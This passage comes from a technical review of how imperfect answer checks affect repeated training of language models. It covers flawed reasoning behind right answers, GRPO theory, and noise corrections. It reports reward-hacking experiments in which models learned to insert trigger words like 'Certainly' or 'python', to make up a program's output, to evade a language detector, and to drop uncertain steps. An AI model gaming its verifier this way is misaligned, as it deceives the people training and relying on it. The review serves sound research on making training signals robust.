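False positives can also grow. If the model gets each of the two steps right only 40% of the time, 69% of passing solutions are flawed in the first round, 83% in the second and 96% in the third. The loop converges on a model that always makes both mistakes and always passes. Chang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the model never does worse than guessing. Their extension to uneven errors similarly requires that no wrong result be more likely than it would be under random guessing, a condition that a model with a firm misconception would violate.

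The assumption that the second step cannot look back at the question is the hardest to accept for language models, which read the question along with everything they have written since. Chang and colleagues also analyse the case where it can. The model then learns from the flawed solutions to give the right answer when it sees the same question followed by the same wrong intermediate result. After one round, the second step always reaches the right answer whatever came before it, so every output passes and the flawed solutions stay in the training data permanently. An answer check that always makes the same errors had the same effect on a single prompt.

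They reply that real models nearly satisfy the assumption because they mostly rely on a few recent steps when writing the next one. That is plausible for long calculations, but less so when a model trains repeatedly on a small set of problems and can memorise each question's answer.

Their experiments don't settle the matter, because the setup built in the assumptions. They trained GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Phi-3-mini on small tasks such as converting numbers to binary, gave the models only the previous step as input, and restricted their outputs to the valid results. Flawed solutions became rarer with each round. Accuracy rose faster than predicted because the trained models produced the most common transitions even more often than those appeared in their training data.

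### A similar theorem for GRPO

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a related result without modelling individual steps. Let s be the share of outputs with correct reasoning. An output has the right answer with probability π₁ if its reasoning is correct and π₀ if its reasoning is incorrect. (They call these probabilities α and β, but neither is an error rate.) They assume that π₁ > π₀, that the group of outputs for each prompt is large enough to give stable averages, and that rewards vary within the group.

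GRPO's rescaled reward, called the advantage, is positive for outputs that the update makes more probable. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantage is

(1 − s)(π₁ − π₀)/σ for correct reasoning, and

−s(π₁ − π₀)/σ for incorrect reasoning.

The first is positive and the second negative exactly when π₁ exceeds π₀. Wen and colleagues conclude that training steadily increases the share of correct reasoning, and they measure it in trained models.

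The averages are correct, but they don't prove the conclusion. Incorrect reasoning has a negative average advantage because most of it leads to wrong answers. A flawed positive has the right answer, so it gets the same positive advantage as a valid solution. On the prompt with 20% valid, 5% flawed and 75% wrong outputs, the advantage is 1.73 for every pass and −0.58 for every fail. Training removes the wrong outputs first. As they disappear, the incorrect reasoning that remains mostly passes, so π₀ rises towards 1 and the gap closes. Wen and colleagues expect π₀ to fall during training and the gap to widen, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

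Correct reasoning can become less common even while it passes more often than incorrect reasoning. In the example with five valid methods and one flawed one, correct reasoning always passes and incorrect reasoning sometimes fails, so the theorem's condition holds at every stage. Yet the share of valid solutions rises to 37% and then falls to 5%. A steady rise would also require each update to scale an output's probability according to its advantage alone, whereas the effect of an ordinary gradient step depends on how common the output already is.

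The model that chooses between guessing and reasoning satisfies the condition too. Wen and colleagues would class a failed attempt at sound reasoning as incorrect, so on the hard prompts π₁ is 1 and π₀ is 0.13. But a guess passes more often than an attempt at sound reasoning (25% against 10%), so GRPO, like filtering, would make the model guess more often.

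## What experiments show about flawed reasoning over repeated training

In theory, flawed positives can spread, persist or die out, and the pass rate may rise in all three cases. Finding out which happens requires checking the reasoning as well as the answers, but most studies of repeated filtering report results only for the answers.

### Expert iteration with human readers

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, 2022) ran five rounds of expert iteration on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model and kept the model from the round with the lowest final-answer error. In the simplest version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and those with the right answer could enter the training set. Human annotators then read 200 right-answer solutions from each finished model and marked the first major mistake, meaning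 a false statement or a step the model would have to undo to solve the problem.

The loop had two starting points, the base model with five worked examples in its prompt and the same model after fine-tuning on GSM8K's human-written solutions. At test time, each model's final answer was the majority vote over 96 attempts.

| Model | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
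| Five worked examples in the prompt | 41.5% | – |
| The same, then filtering on final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| The same, then filtering on final answers | 20.2% | 12.1% |

A model trained on filtered solutions, starting from five examples, performed almost as well as one fine-tuned on thousands of human solutions, but its correct answers came from flawed reasoning nearly twice as often. In one solution, it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and then correctly multiplied by 2.

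Only the second starting point had its reasoning measured both before and after the loop. Combining the two columns shows that the share of problems with a right answer and sound reasoning rose from 68.8% to 70.1%, while the share with a right answer and flawed reasoning rose from 8.9% to 9.7%. The flawed share of right answers rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, which was not a statistically significant change. The annotators also disagreed so much that the 12.1% would fall to 4.6% if both had to find a mistake and rise to 19.6% if one was enough. The result fits the prediction that an answer check preserves the mixture of sound and flawed solutions, but a moderate change in either direction is also possible.

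For the other starting point, nobody measured the reasoning before training, so the 19.8% could have been inherited from the starting model or amplified by training. In this version, Uesato and colleagues discarded each round's training set before the next, because early solutions contained many mistakes that they did not want the model to imitate. They also kept every passing solution, whereas they kept only one per problem when starting from human solutions. Keeping one per problem gives hard problems more weight, which would normally raise the flawed share, so this difference is unlikely to explain why the version that started from human solutions had fewer flawed solutions.

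They tried two other filters. One kept whichever of 96 solutions scored highest with a reward model trained to predict whether the final answer would be right. In the other, the model proposed 96 versions of the next step each time, and a reward model trained on human judgements of individual steps picked one. In the comparison below, a reward model also helped choose among the 96 attempts at test time.

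| Starting point | Filter during training | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Final answer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples | Reward model trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | No further training | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Final answer | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
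| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

When training started from five examples, filtering with a reward model more than halved the share of solutions with flawed reasoning, even though the reward model had learned only from final answers. Its judgements of individual steps matched annotators' labels 85% of the time, but matched labels based on final answers, which it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a network can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer internally.

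When training started from human solutions, the choice of filter made no measurable difference to the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues conclude that low reasoning error requires feedback on steps, or a reward model that imitates it. This conclusion depends heavily on their counting human-written solutions as feedback on steps. Their results more directly support the narrower claim that a loop starting with sound reasoning can filter on final answers without obvious harm, at least for five rounds of grade-school arithmetic. They expect filtering on final answers to work less well in other subjects, because in arithmetic a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

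### True-or-false questions

Wrong reasoning is much less likely to lead to a wrong answer when there are only two possible answers. In *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) ran STaR on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model is given rules, often about invented creatures, and has to decide whether a statement about one individual is true or false.

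LogicGuide certifies individual deductions. The model first translates the rules into a formal language. Whenever it starts to write a deduction, a theorem-proving program lists everything that follows in one step, and LogicGuide restricts the model's next words to that list. LogicGuide cannot guarantee that the model translated the rules correctly, but a bad translation usually left the model unable to reach any conclusion. Guided models formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions.

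Poesia and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B for two rounds, attempting 200 problems that needed between one and five deductions. They compared three training sets:

- Unguided solutions with the right answer brought no meaningful improvement.
- Guided solutions with the right answer raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round. This set still included solutions in which the model made a few valid deductions and then guessed.
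- Guided solutions whose answer LogicGuide had certified raised accuracy to as much as 86%.

The last two training sets came from the same guided procedure, so the gap between 80% and 86% is the best evidence of the filter's effect. The stricter filter did better even though it kept fewer solutions. The larger gap between guided and unguided training also reflects the tool's help in writing the solutions. The experiment covers one model and few problems, and it measures answer accuracy rather than how often the trained models reasoned soundly.

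Problems in ProofWriter, a second logic dataset, contain surface clues to the answer. Poesia and colleagues left it out of the STaR experiment because, they report, models quickly learn to use these clues during fine-tuning. PrOntoQA includes irrelevant rules that make such clues useless.

Training on unguided right answers can still improve accuracy. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo once on 120 correct solutions to longer problems from both datasets, then tested it on ReClor, a set of four-option questions from standardised exams. Accuracy was 52.5% before training, 58.3% after training on unguided solutions and 65% after training on guided ones. The model answered the exam questions without LogicGuide, so the advantage of guided training carried over to problems that the tool could not check.

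### Confidence after three rounds of STaR

Filtering might also make a model worse at recognising its own wrong answers, because the training set contains no failures. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *EPICAR* after three rounds of STaR on MATH. They asked each model whether its answer was correct and took the probability of "yes" as its confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, so 0 is perfect.

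| Model | Accuracy on MATH | Calibration error on MATH | Calibration error on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3% → 3.5% | 0.841 → 0.838 | 0.841 → 0.840 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6% → 7.4% | 0.376 → 0.382 | 0.303 → 0.284 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3% → 13.5% | 0.496 → 0.494 | 0.329 → 0.338 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4% → 38.2% | 0.101 → 0.124 | 0.445 → 0.541 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7% → 43.2% | 0.093 → 0.273 | 0.364 → 0.099 |
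| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9% → 49.5% | 0.196 → 0.179 | 0.215 → 0.215 |

The figures reported by Yeom and colleagues don't show the consistent loss of reliability they describe. On MATH, calibration became much worse for Qwen-3-4B and changed little for the other five models. On GSM8K, Qwen-3-4B became much better calibrated. One possible explanation for both results is that training made the model more confident about everything. It would then become overconfident on MATH, where it is right 43% of the time, and less underconfident on GSM8K, where it is right 86% of the time. This is only a guess, because the calibration error doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

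The Llama models' accuracy on MATH barely changed, so they are a weak test of how successful training affects confidence. Calibration is also a poor measure of reasoning, because a model that is confident in a correct answer counts as well calibrated even if it reached that answer through errors that cancelled out.

Uesato and colleagues found a more direct link between reasoning and reliability when they let models decline the 30% of questions on which the reward model was least confident. This cut final-answer errors about fivefold for the model trained on human solutions, but only threefold for the model trained using five examples and final-answer filtering. They suggest that the reward model can judge an answer more reliably when sound steps lead to it, though they did not test this.

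None of these three studies examined the reasoning after every round. The available measurements over the course of training come from online reinforcement learning.

### How online reinforcement learning differs

Expert iteration filters out failed outputs, which gives them a weight of zero. Methods such as GRPO use the same pass/fail verdicts but also train against failures. If P is the fraction of a prompt's outputs that pass, each pass gets a weight of √((1 − P)/P) and each failure gets −√(P/(1 − P)). At a pass rate of 90%, these weights are 0.33 and −3, so one failure counts as much as nine passes.

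Online methods also draw new samples after a few updates. A run may refresh its samples hundreds of times, whereas STaR and ReST-EM usually stop after a few large rounds. Any change in the model therefore affects its training data sooner, and a small advantage has many more rounds in which to accumulate.

### A steady share of flawed positives

Ding and colleagues tracked flawed positives during a run of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to check its correct answers for invalid reasoning steps. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30% throughout. Using the same judge, they also found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of correct answers from three different models before any training.

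They argue that flawed positives help early in training, when the model can rarely produce a sound solution, and hold it back later. As part of their evidence, they simulated training stages by sorting problems by how often a model solved them. They treated the rarely solved problems as an early stage and found the most flawed reasoning there. But this compares different problems at a single moment, and the earlier calculations showed that false positives are concentrated on hard prompts even if they don't help the model learn. If the simulated stages described real training, the share of flawed reasoning should have fallen as accuracy rose, but it did not in their own training run.

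Their other evidence is stronger because it comes from changing the training. In a second run, they gave flawed positives the same negative reward as wrong answers. The model's AIME 2024 score improved more slowly at first but ended well above the ordinary run's score.

The later gain supports the claim that flawed positives hold the model back. The slow start is harder to interpret, because penalising flawed positives also reduces the number of positive examples when they are scarcest, and removes some sound solutions if the judge flags them by mistake. A run that penalised a random 30% of right answers would show how much of the delay comes from having fewer examples. Ding and colleagues took the early benefit of flawed positives as real, and designed a method that penalises them only once the model succeeds more often than it fails.

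### A rising share of sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues found the opposite trend. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with a method similar to GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics questions, and had an 8-billion-parameter model judge the reasoning. For each question, they calculated the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning, then averaged over questions. This average rose from the first steps of training onward.

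It rose both for questions that the original model could sometimes solve and for those it had failed in all 64 attempts. After 180 steps, most of the easier questions had a pass rate close to 100%, yet a substantial fraction of the right answers to them still had flawed reasoning. The pass rate alone would have suggested that the model had nearly finished learning these questions. On the harder questions, the share of answers that were right grew faster than the share of right answers that had sound reasoning.

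The two studies used different models and judges, which might explain the disagreement. They may also have averaged differently. Ding and colleagues report a share of all right-answer outputs, whereas Wen and colleagues give each question equal weight. The two averages can move differently when training brings in more passes from hard questions. In this invented example, half the questions are easy and half are hard.

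| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions: pass rate | 60% | 90% |
| Easy questions: flawed share of passes | 25% | 20% |
| Hard questions: pass rate | 10% | 50% |
| Hard questions: flawed share of passes | 60% | 48% |
| Flawed share of all passing outputs | 30% | 30% |
| Average flawed share per question | 42.5% | 34% |

Reasoning improves on both easy and hard questions, but the hard ones supply a larger proportion of the passing outputs later on, so the overall share of passing outputs with flawed reasoning does not change. This share measures how much flawed reasoning the training set contains. The per-question average is the better guide to whether the model is learning to reason soundly on the same questions. Publishing both figures for one run would settle whether the studies disagree.

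### Counting success only when the reasoning is sound

Wen and colleagues used the same judge to address a dispute about what models learn from reinforcement learning. Other researchers had found that an untrained model can match or overtake its trained version on pass@k when k is large. Some concluded that training only makes existing solutions more frequent, while reducing variety. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the untrained model's successes were lucky, so they counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was also sound.

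If G sampled outputs include D with a right answer and sound reasoning, their estimate for k attempts is

1 − C(G − D, k) / C(G, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of the eight cookie solutions, three passed and two of those were sound. The ordinary estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 10/28, or 64%, and the stricter one is 1 − 15/28, or 46%.

The difference can be much larger when k is, because lucky answers accumulate over many attempts, as random guesses do on AIME.

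The study compared the original Qwen2.5-32B with a public version trained by reinforcement learning. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the original model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but under the stricter count the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially wide on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the original model's training data ended. The benefit was less clear on two easier sets, and there was none on a set with many physics problems.

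A judge's mistakes also add up over many attempts, since one wrongly cleared solution counts as a success. Wen and colleagues therefore had the judge check each solution several times, and the gap on AIME remained even when every check had to agree. Such mistakes would also tend to help the untrained model more, because it writes more flawed solutions. A judge that favours the trained model's style would instead help the trained model, and Wen and colleagues rely on hand inspection of selected cases to rule that out.

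These results show that training on final answers can improve reasoning, but not that flawed reasoning eventually disappears.

### Verifiers with deliberate errors

Because judges of reasoning make mistakes, the experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* used a task that a program can check exactly. Two models learned to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers through 500 steps of online reinforcement learning. The researchers changed the verifier in controlled ways and then tested the models on 500 new problems. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B answered 20.6% correctly and OLMo3-7B 16.2%.

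| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
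| Passes any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The verifier's error rate before training was a poor predictor of how much harm it did. When the verifier passed a random half of wrong answers, scores fell by 3 to 6 points. When it passed any output containing "python", the models lost the ability to do the task, even though such outputs were rare at the start and the initial false positive rate was therefore very low.

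The two trigger words had different effects because the models learned different behaviours along with them. The "Certainly" model opened with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Every output passed, so selection could no longer improve the model, and training soon stalled. The "python" model wrote a short program and then made up the program's output.

To generalise from these two words, the researchers repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases. For each phrase, they measured how common it was before training and whether outputs containing it were better or worse than average. They expressed this second quantity as the average advantage that an exact verifier would give those outputs. Four of the OLMo runs show the pattern:

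| Phrase that guarantees a pass | Frequency before training | Average true advantage | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last phrase came from the instructions in the prompt, and the model ended up repeating those instructions without answering. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers, but it was less common, and the model stopped using it. The simple model of competing approaches would predict that this phrase spreads, because outputs containing it always passed while most others failed at first. Perhaps the model's general style changed too quickly for a phrase that fitted only some solutions to spread. Each phrase was tested in only one run, so the exact boundary between spreading and vanishing is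 uncertain.

The main pattern also held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. Random errors and systematic false negatives caused delays, "Certainly" caused a plateau and "python" caused a collapse.

### Errors a model can learn to produce

The findings are consistent with each other if the damage depends on whether training can teach the model to trigger the verifier's error. This requires that some recognisable behaviour earns undeserved passes on many prompts, and that the model shows this behaviour often enough for training to reinforce it.

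Random errors don't meet the first condition, because nothing the model does makes them more likely. Length was also hard for the models to exploit. When the verifier passed any output whose length fell within a certain range, the false positive rate usually stayed below 0.3 and training only slowed. Wide ranges did more harm, as did ranges around 300 tokens, close to the length the models' answers would have reached anyway.

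A learnable verifier error also did less harm when it was less consistent. When "python" earned an undeserved pass 80% of the time instead of always, training took much longer but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the error and learned almost as well as with an exact verifier. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned normally despite the faulty verifier.

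When a verifier rejects correct answers (false negatives), by contrast, a model gains by learning to avoid the rejections. One verifier rejected every answer in English, and at first nearly all the correct answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive text that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

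Weak code tests seem hard to exploit in a general way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, which fixed its hypotheses in advance, found that leaks in the tests inflated the reward during training but hardly changed accuracy on held-out problems, and that the mass of false positives did not grow. A missing test helps only programs with a particular bug on a particular task, so a habit that lets a wrong program pass on one problem may not help on the next. A suite with a more uniform weakness, such as one that never checks empty inputs, might give a different result.

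Flawed reasoning behind right answers is also easier to learn when the same flaw works across many problems. Whether errors in an arithmetic problem cancel out depends on its numbers, which may be why Uesato and colleagues saw little change over five rounds. Ordinary STaR brought no meaningful gain on PrOntoQA, where guessing "true" or "false" works equally well on every problem. Ding and colleagues also found that a more detailed reward can create a new learnable error. When they scored outputs by the proportion of steps before the first mistake, the model began to leave out uncertain steps.

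An estimate of α therefore needs a description of the errors behind it. A verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers for unrelated reasons may be safer than one that accepts only 1%, all because they contain the same phrase.

### What carries over to expert iteration

Some of these results should also hold for filtering and fine-tuning. If every output passes, conditioning on passing leaves the model unchanged, so the expected update is zero. Expert iteration would then stall as the models trained with "Certainly" did, apart from random drift. The effect of the starting mixture also applies to expert iteration, which is the method Uesato and colleagues used to get their results.

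Collapse is less certain, because filtering discards failed ordinary attempts without training the model against them. Suppose 1% of outputs contain a trigger that always passes the verifier but never accompanies a correct answer, while ordinary attempts succeed 20% of the time. If training changes how often the model uses the trigger, each round raises the trigger's odds by a factor of one over the success rate of ordinary attempts. The trigger stops spreading once ordinary attempts always succeed, so its final share depends on how fast those attempts improve.

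| Growth in ordinary success rate per round | Rounds until it reaches 100% | Final share of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Triples | 2 | 8% |
| Rises by half | 4 | 36% |
| Rises by a fifth | 9 | 97% |

By this calculation, a model that quickly learns the real task suffers modest damage, and a slow learner collapses even without negative gradients. But by the same reasoning, we would have expected "let me verify" to spread, so the calculation needs testing. The obvious experiment is to run ReST-EM with the faulty verifiers from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, including the random ones, for more than the usual two or three rounds.

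The early benefit that Ding and colleagues propose is also untested in expert iteration. Flawed positives might help more there, since a prompt without a pass contributes nothing to the round. Poesia and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since their strictest filter excluded uncertified answers from the first round and still produced the best model. However, a model may learn little from guesses on true-or-false questions, whereas a long mathematical solution with one bad step contains many good steps.

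It is also unclear whether repeated filtering would produce the steady share that Ding and colleagues found or the improvement that Wen and colleagues found. Exact refitting to the solutions that pass an answer check would keep their proportions on each prompt constant after the first round, but training on one prompt affects a real network's solutions to others, so the proportions could change. Expert iteration makes this easy to check because the training set from each round is saved. Reviewers could inspect a few hundred solutions from every round, using the same problems each time, without knowing which round they came from.

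## Giving the verifier's likelihood more information

A pass/fail verdict is a single bit. If the trainer weights outputs using only the prompt and the verdict, each prompt has two weights, one for passing outputs and one for failing outputs. Valid solutions and flawed positives for the same prompt both pass, so they get the same weight and appear in the training data in the same proportion as the model generated them.

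Knowing the verifier's error rates does not remove this limit. It shows how many of a prompt's passing outputs are valid, but not which ones. If s is the share of all the prompt's outputs that are valid, its pass rate is P = (1 − β)s + α(1 − s), so

s = (P − α) / (1 − α − β).

The hard prompt from the M-step examples passes 5% of the time, with 1% valid solutions and 4% flawed positives. Its α is 4.04% and its β is zero, so the formula correctly gives s = 1%. A trainer who knew this could give the prompt less weight, but that would also reduce the weight on its valid solutions. The formula must use that prompt's own α, because using the easy prompt's 6.25% gives an impossible valid share of −1.3%.

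An estimate of β shows how many sound solutions the verifier has rejected. The trainer can then restore some rejected outputs, for instance after rechecking them, but the flawed positives stay in the training set.

### Correcting for known error rates

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai and colleagues derive two corrections for online reinforcement learning. Both assume that the verifier flips the true verdict at random, with the same α and β for every output. The backward correction replaces the verdict v with

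(v − α) / (1 − α − β),

which averages 1 over valid outputs and 0 over invalid ones. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, a pass is worth 1.29 and a fail −0.14. The forward correction needs only β. It gives every pass a weight of β and every fail a weight of β − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. Valid outputs then have an average weight of zero and invalid ones an average weight of −(1 − α − β). Training lowers the probability of invalid outputs and, since probabilities add up to 1, raises that of valid ones.

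Under these assumptions, the uncorrected update points in the right direction on average. The noisy verdict averages α over invalid outputs and 1 − β over valid ones, which is the true reward multiplied by 1 − α − β, plus α. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average gradient, so the noise only shrinks the average update. The corrections change the update's size and the point at which a weight turns negative. Cai and colleagues note that this can still matter in GRPO, which clips large updates.

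They also show that GRPO's usual rescaling, which subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, would cancel both corrections, because it gives the same values for every increasing linear function of v. They therefore leave it out.

In their tests with a real answer checker, a small judge model called TinyV rechecked some of the outputs that the checker had rejected. Outputs that TinyV approved regained credit, and the rechecks also provided a running estimate of β.

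| Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks (%) | Before training | Answer checker | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points on all four models. Appeals alone did worse than the plain checker on three of them, perhaps because TinyV also restored credit to wrong outputs. The experiment doesn't clearly separate the effect of the error rates from that of dropping GRPO's rescaling. In a test with a true β of 0.2, the forward correction worked about equally well for any assumed β from 0.1 to 0.3, so the exact rate may matter little.

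Cai and colleagues also tried a verifier whose β was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. But the false positive rate was 20% for every format, so we can learn little from this result about false positives that share a recognisable feature.

Neither correction can remove flawed positives, which are not random flips. On the three-class prompt (20% valid, 5% flawed, 75% wrong), an answer check has α = 1/16 and β = 0. The backward correction then gives each pass a reward of 1 and each fail a reward of −1/15. These rewards average zero over the invalid outputs, but every flawed positive still gets the same credit as a valid solution. Cai and colleagues identify the remaining bias as a covariance between an output's weight and the direction in which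 it moves the model. This covariance can be large when the outputs that wrongly pass share a style.

Wrong stored answers also break the assumption. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that earlier reports of successful training on entirely wrong labels had used data that included correct labels. After they re-checked the labels, training on truly wrong answers gave accuracy 8–10% below training on clean data, and published improvements to the algorithm did about as badly as basic GRPO. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction failed on such labels even with the true error rates. When the stored answer is wrong, correct solutions fail and solutions with one particular wrong answer pass, so a correction based on average error rates can't fix the reward for that question. Gupta and Joshi also say that nobody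 has tested either correction against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

### A second check

To separate valid solutions from flawed positives, the trainer needs evidence that differs between them. Suppose a second check passes 90% of valid solutions and 30% of flawed positives. By Bayes' rule, keeping only outputs that pass both checks multiplies the odds of valid to flawed by 0.9/0.3, or 3. On the easy prompt, the odds rise from 4 to 12, so the flawed share falls from 20% to 1/13, or about 8%.

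| | Easy prompt, answer check | Easy prompt, both checks | Hard prompt, answer check | Hard prompt, both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid solutions that pass | 20% | 18% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Flawed positives that pass | 5% | 1.5% | 4% | 1.2% |
| Flawed share of passes | 20% | 8% | 80% | 57% |
| Chance of no pass in 32 attempts | 0.01% | 0.1% | 19% | 51% |

The same check leaves most of the hard prompt's training data flawed. Reducing the flawed share to 8% would require a check that passes 90% of valid solutions and under 2% of flawed ones. The certificates that Poesia and colleagues required for logic puzzles come much closer to this standard than a judge model usually does.

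The effect of later rounds depends on how the second check errs. If its mistakes are random, exact refitting triples the odds of a sound solution every round, and the share of flawed solutions on the easy prompt falls to 2.7% and then 0.9%. If it always accepts the same 30% of flawed solutions, the share stays at 8%, because everything left in the model's outputs passes both checks.

Adding a third check has a similar problem, because it helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the second. With independent errors, a third check of the same quality would cut the flawed share from 8% to 2.7% within one round. If a flawed solution that has fooled the second check fools the third 80% of the time, the share falls only to 7%, although the third check still discards a tenth of the remaining valid solutions. Judge models tend to make the same mistakes as one another. Gupta and Joshi cite a method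 that accounts for these correlations when combining judges' votes, but in one test it closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

### Requiring one program to fit several images

The cleanest way to get nearly independent checks is to apply one solution to several problems. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues, 2017) uses a dataset of sentences about images of coloured shapes. A model has to turn each sentence into a program that returns true or false for an image. The training data gives the correct truth value but not the program, so a meaningless program passes about half the time.

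Each sentence in the dataset comes with four images. Goldman and colleagues counted a program as passing only if it gave the right truth value for all four, which cuts the chance of a random success from 1/2 to 1/16. Their training objective is still the total probability of the programs that pass.

One in sixteen is still a high false positive rate when correct programs are rare. If 1% of the programs that a model tries are correct and the others answer at random, these are the shares of passing programs that are correct:

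| Images that a program must fit | Chance that a random program passes | Correct share of passing programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 14% |
| 8 | 1/256 | 72% |

The basic method failed on this dataset. Goldman and colleagues blame spurious programs and the difficulty of finding any correct program. They replaced words such as "yellow" and "square" with their types, so that a sentence about three yellow squares and one about two blue circles could share an abstract form. During the search, they added to the candidates the abstract programs that had earned the highest average reward over all sentences of that form. A program that had passed by luck on one sentence would usually fail on the others. The full system reached 82.5% accuracy, 14.7 points above the previous best. It also used training examples generated from 106 hand-annotated forms, so this gain does not isolate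 the effect of averaging.

The figure of 1/16 assumes that a program's successes on the four images are independent. A program that always returns true passes all four images if their labels are all true, and it would also pass any further images labelled true. Extra cases can rule out a spurious program only if the correct program gives a different answer on at least one of them.

The flawed cookie solution would fail a test of this kind. Its underlying method adds the batches to the dozens, then multiplies and divides by 12, which gives 4 + 2 = 6. With five batches and 20 people, the correct answer is still 6 cookies each, but the flawed method gives 7. A program is easy to test this way because it takes new numbers as input, but someone would have to convert a written solution into a program first. Asking the model to solve the altered problem afresh tests the model rather than the solution,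 because the model may use a different method the second time.

### Agreement among solutions and between sentences

Extra cases can help even when nobody knows their correct answers. Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, took all the programs that had passed for a sentence and ran them on about 80 other images, chosen because their sentences had similar wording. They scored each program by the proportion of images on which it returned the same truth value as the majority of the programs, and removed those that scored below 0.8 from the training set.

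The idea relies on correct programs agreeing with one another while spurious ones go wrong in different ways. To test it, Lee, Kim and Jung labelled the programs for 30 sentences by hand. Of the programs removed, 99.5% were spurious, but the filter caught only 40% of all the spurious ones. Requiring perfect agreement raised that share to 82% with almost no loss of precision.

The trained model nevertheless did worse with the stricter setting. The 30 sentences came from the last search of the training run, when the model was already good. Lee, Kim and Jung suggest that early in training the stricter filter removes too many correct programs, which hampers the search. With the threshold at 0.8, the share of test sentences on which the model was right for all four images rose from 74.0% to 75.2%. They got this gain only after enlarging the search. In their first attempt the filter lowered performance,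 presumably because too few programs were available to vote.

Weighting the votes by the model's own probabilities also lowered the test score, from 74.1% with equal votes to 72.5%. Lee, Kim and Jung attribute the drop to a feedback loop that favours spurious programs to which the model already gives high probability. Guu and colleagues addressed the same problem by flattening the EM weights. The score was highest, at 75.2%, when each program's vote depended on how many of the program elements suggested by the sentence's words it contained.

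A vote fails when most of the voters share a mistake. For the sentence "There are 2 black blocks", the programs that tested for exactly two black blocks scored 0.62 and lost to a program that tested for at least two. A program that only checked whether any box contained an object also got a perfect score. On hard prompts, where most passing outputs may be flawed, a majority vote can remove the valid ones.

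Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, looked for agreement between sentences instead. If two sentences both contain the phrase "a yellow object above a black object", their programs should handle it in the same way. Gupta and colleagues added a reward for overlap between the parts of the programs that came from the shared phrase. This reward raised the share of public test sentences answered correctly for all four images from 69.6% to 71.0%. A larger gain, from 61.3% to 69.6%, came from redesigning the programming language so that a phrase could always translate into the same piece of code. In the old language, correct programs for related sentences often looked different, so agreement would have been weak evidence of correctness.

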